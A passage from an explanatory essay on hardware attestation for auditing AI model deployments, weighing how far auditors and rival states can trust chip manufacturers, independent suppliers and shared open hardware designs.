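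### Asking rival suppliers to agree

An auditor could avoid relying on any one manufacturer by requiring evidence from several. In the running example, it already has signatures from a processor maker, such as Intel, and from Nvidia. But the GPU's quote doesn't show which software is using the GPU, so if the processor maker helped the operator, Nvidia's genuine signature would not expose the fraud. The two signatures provide independent checks only if each chip can independently measure the same computation.

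The suppliers also need to be independent of each other. AMD and Nvidia each design their own chips, but one government could give orders to both companies, and TSMC manufactures leading chips for both. An auditor can already check which companies designed, made and certified each chip, and which governments each company answers to.

Comparing results from rival suppliers' hardware, as in Cankaya's guarded room for recomputation, is more reliable than comparing signatures, but the supporting research is at an early stage. SAFER PATH, a prototype that Cankaya cites, was meant to run programs across physically different processors, yet its designers demonstrated it with 30 identical cores on a single chip.

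### Who can reasonably trust a manufacturer

For a commercial audit, trusting the manufacturer seems reasonable. Intel would gain little by helping a customer serve a compressed model, and if anyone found out, every attestation it had ever certified would be in doubt. The essay on permissionless TEEs quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, making the same argument about cloud companies: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

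The argument from reputation assumes that the manufacturer has no stake in the operator, which the auditor should check. A chipmaker that owns shares in an AI company, or sells it a large part of its output, has more reason to help it cheat. Reputation also restrains only those who make the company's decisions. A bribed engineer or a hacker with access to stored keys may not care about the company's future, which is a good reason to prefer servers whose keys Intel claims to have deleted.

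The reputation argument fails between rival states because a company can't refuse a lawful order just to protect its brand. A treaty also makes each side inspect the other. If both used American chips, China would worry that Washington could order the manufacturer to forge attestation quotes for American datacenters, or to add a backdoor for spying on Chinese ones. If both used Chinese chips, the United States would have the same worries about Beijing.

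Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Each side would trust only chips made in its own country. Even domestic chips are expensive, since hardening a supply chain for a national security agency takes years.

Gloria Z is more hopeful about shared hardware. She points out that rivals already depend on the same public encryption methods and the Linux kernel, because anyone can examine them, and thinks rivals could come to share chips in the same way. The comparison is weak because nobody can check a processor against a published copy bit for bit, as anyone can with a Linux kernel they have compiled. She partly acknowledges this when she calls fabrication and supply chains "still quite opaque".

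Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, and the case against a shared chip is very strong on that timescale. Open designs would still be useful for the system's simple devices, such as the one that compares two answers in the guarded room. Each state could make these devices in its own factories from the same published designs, so neither would have to trust the other's copies.
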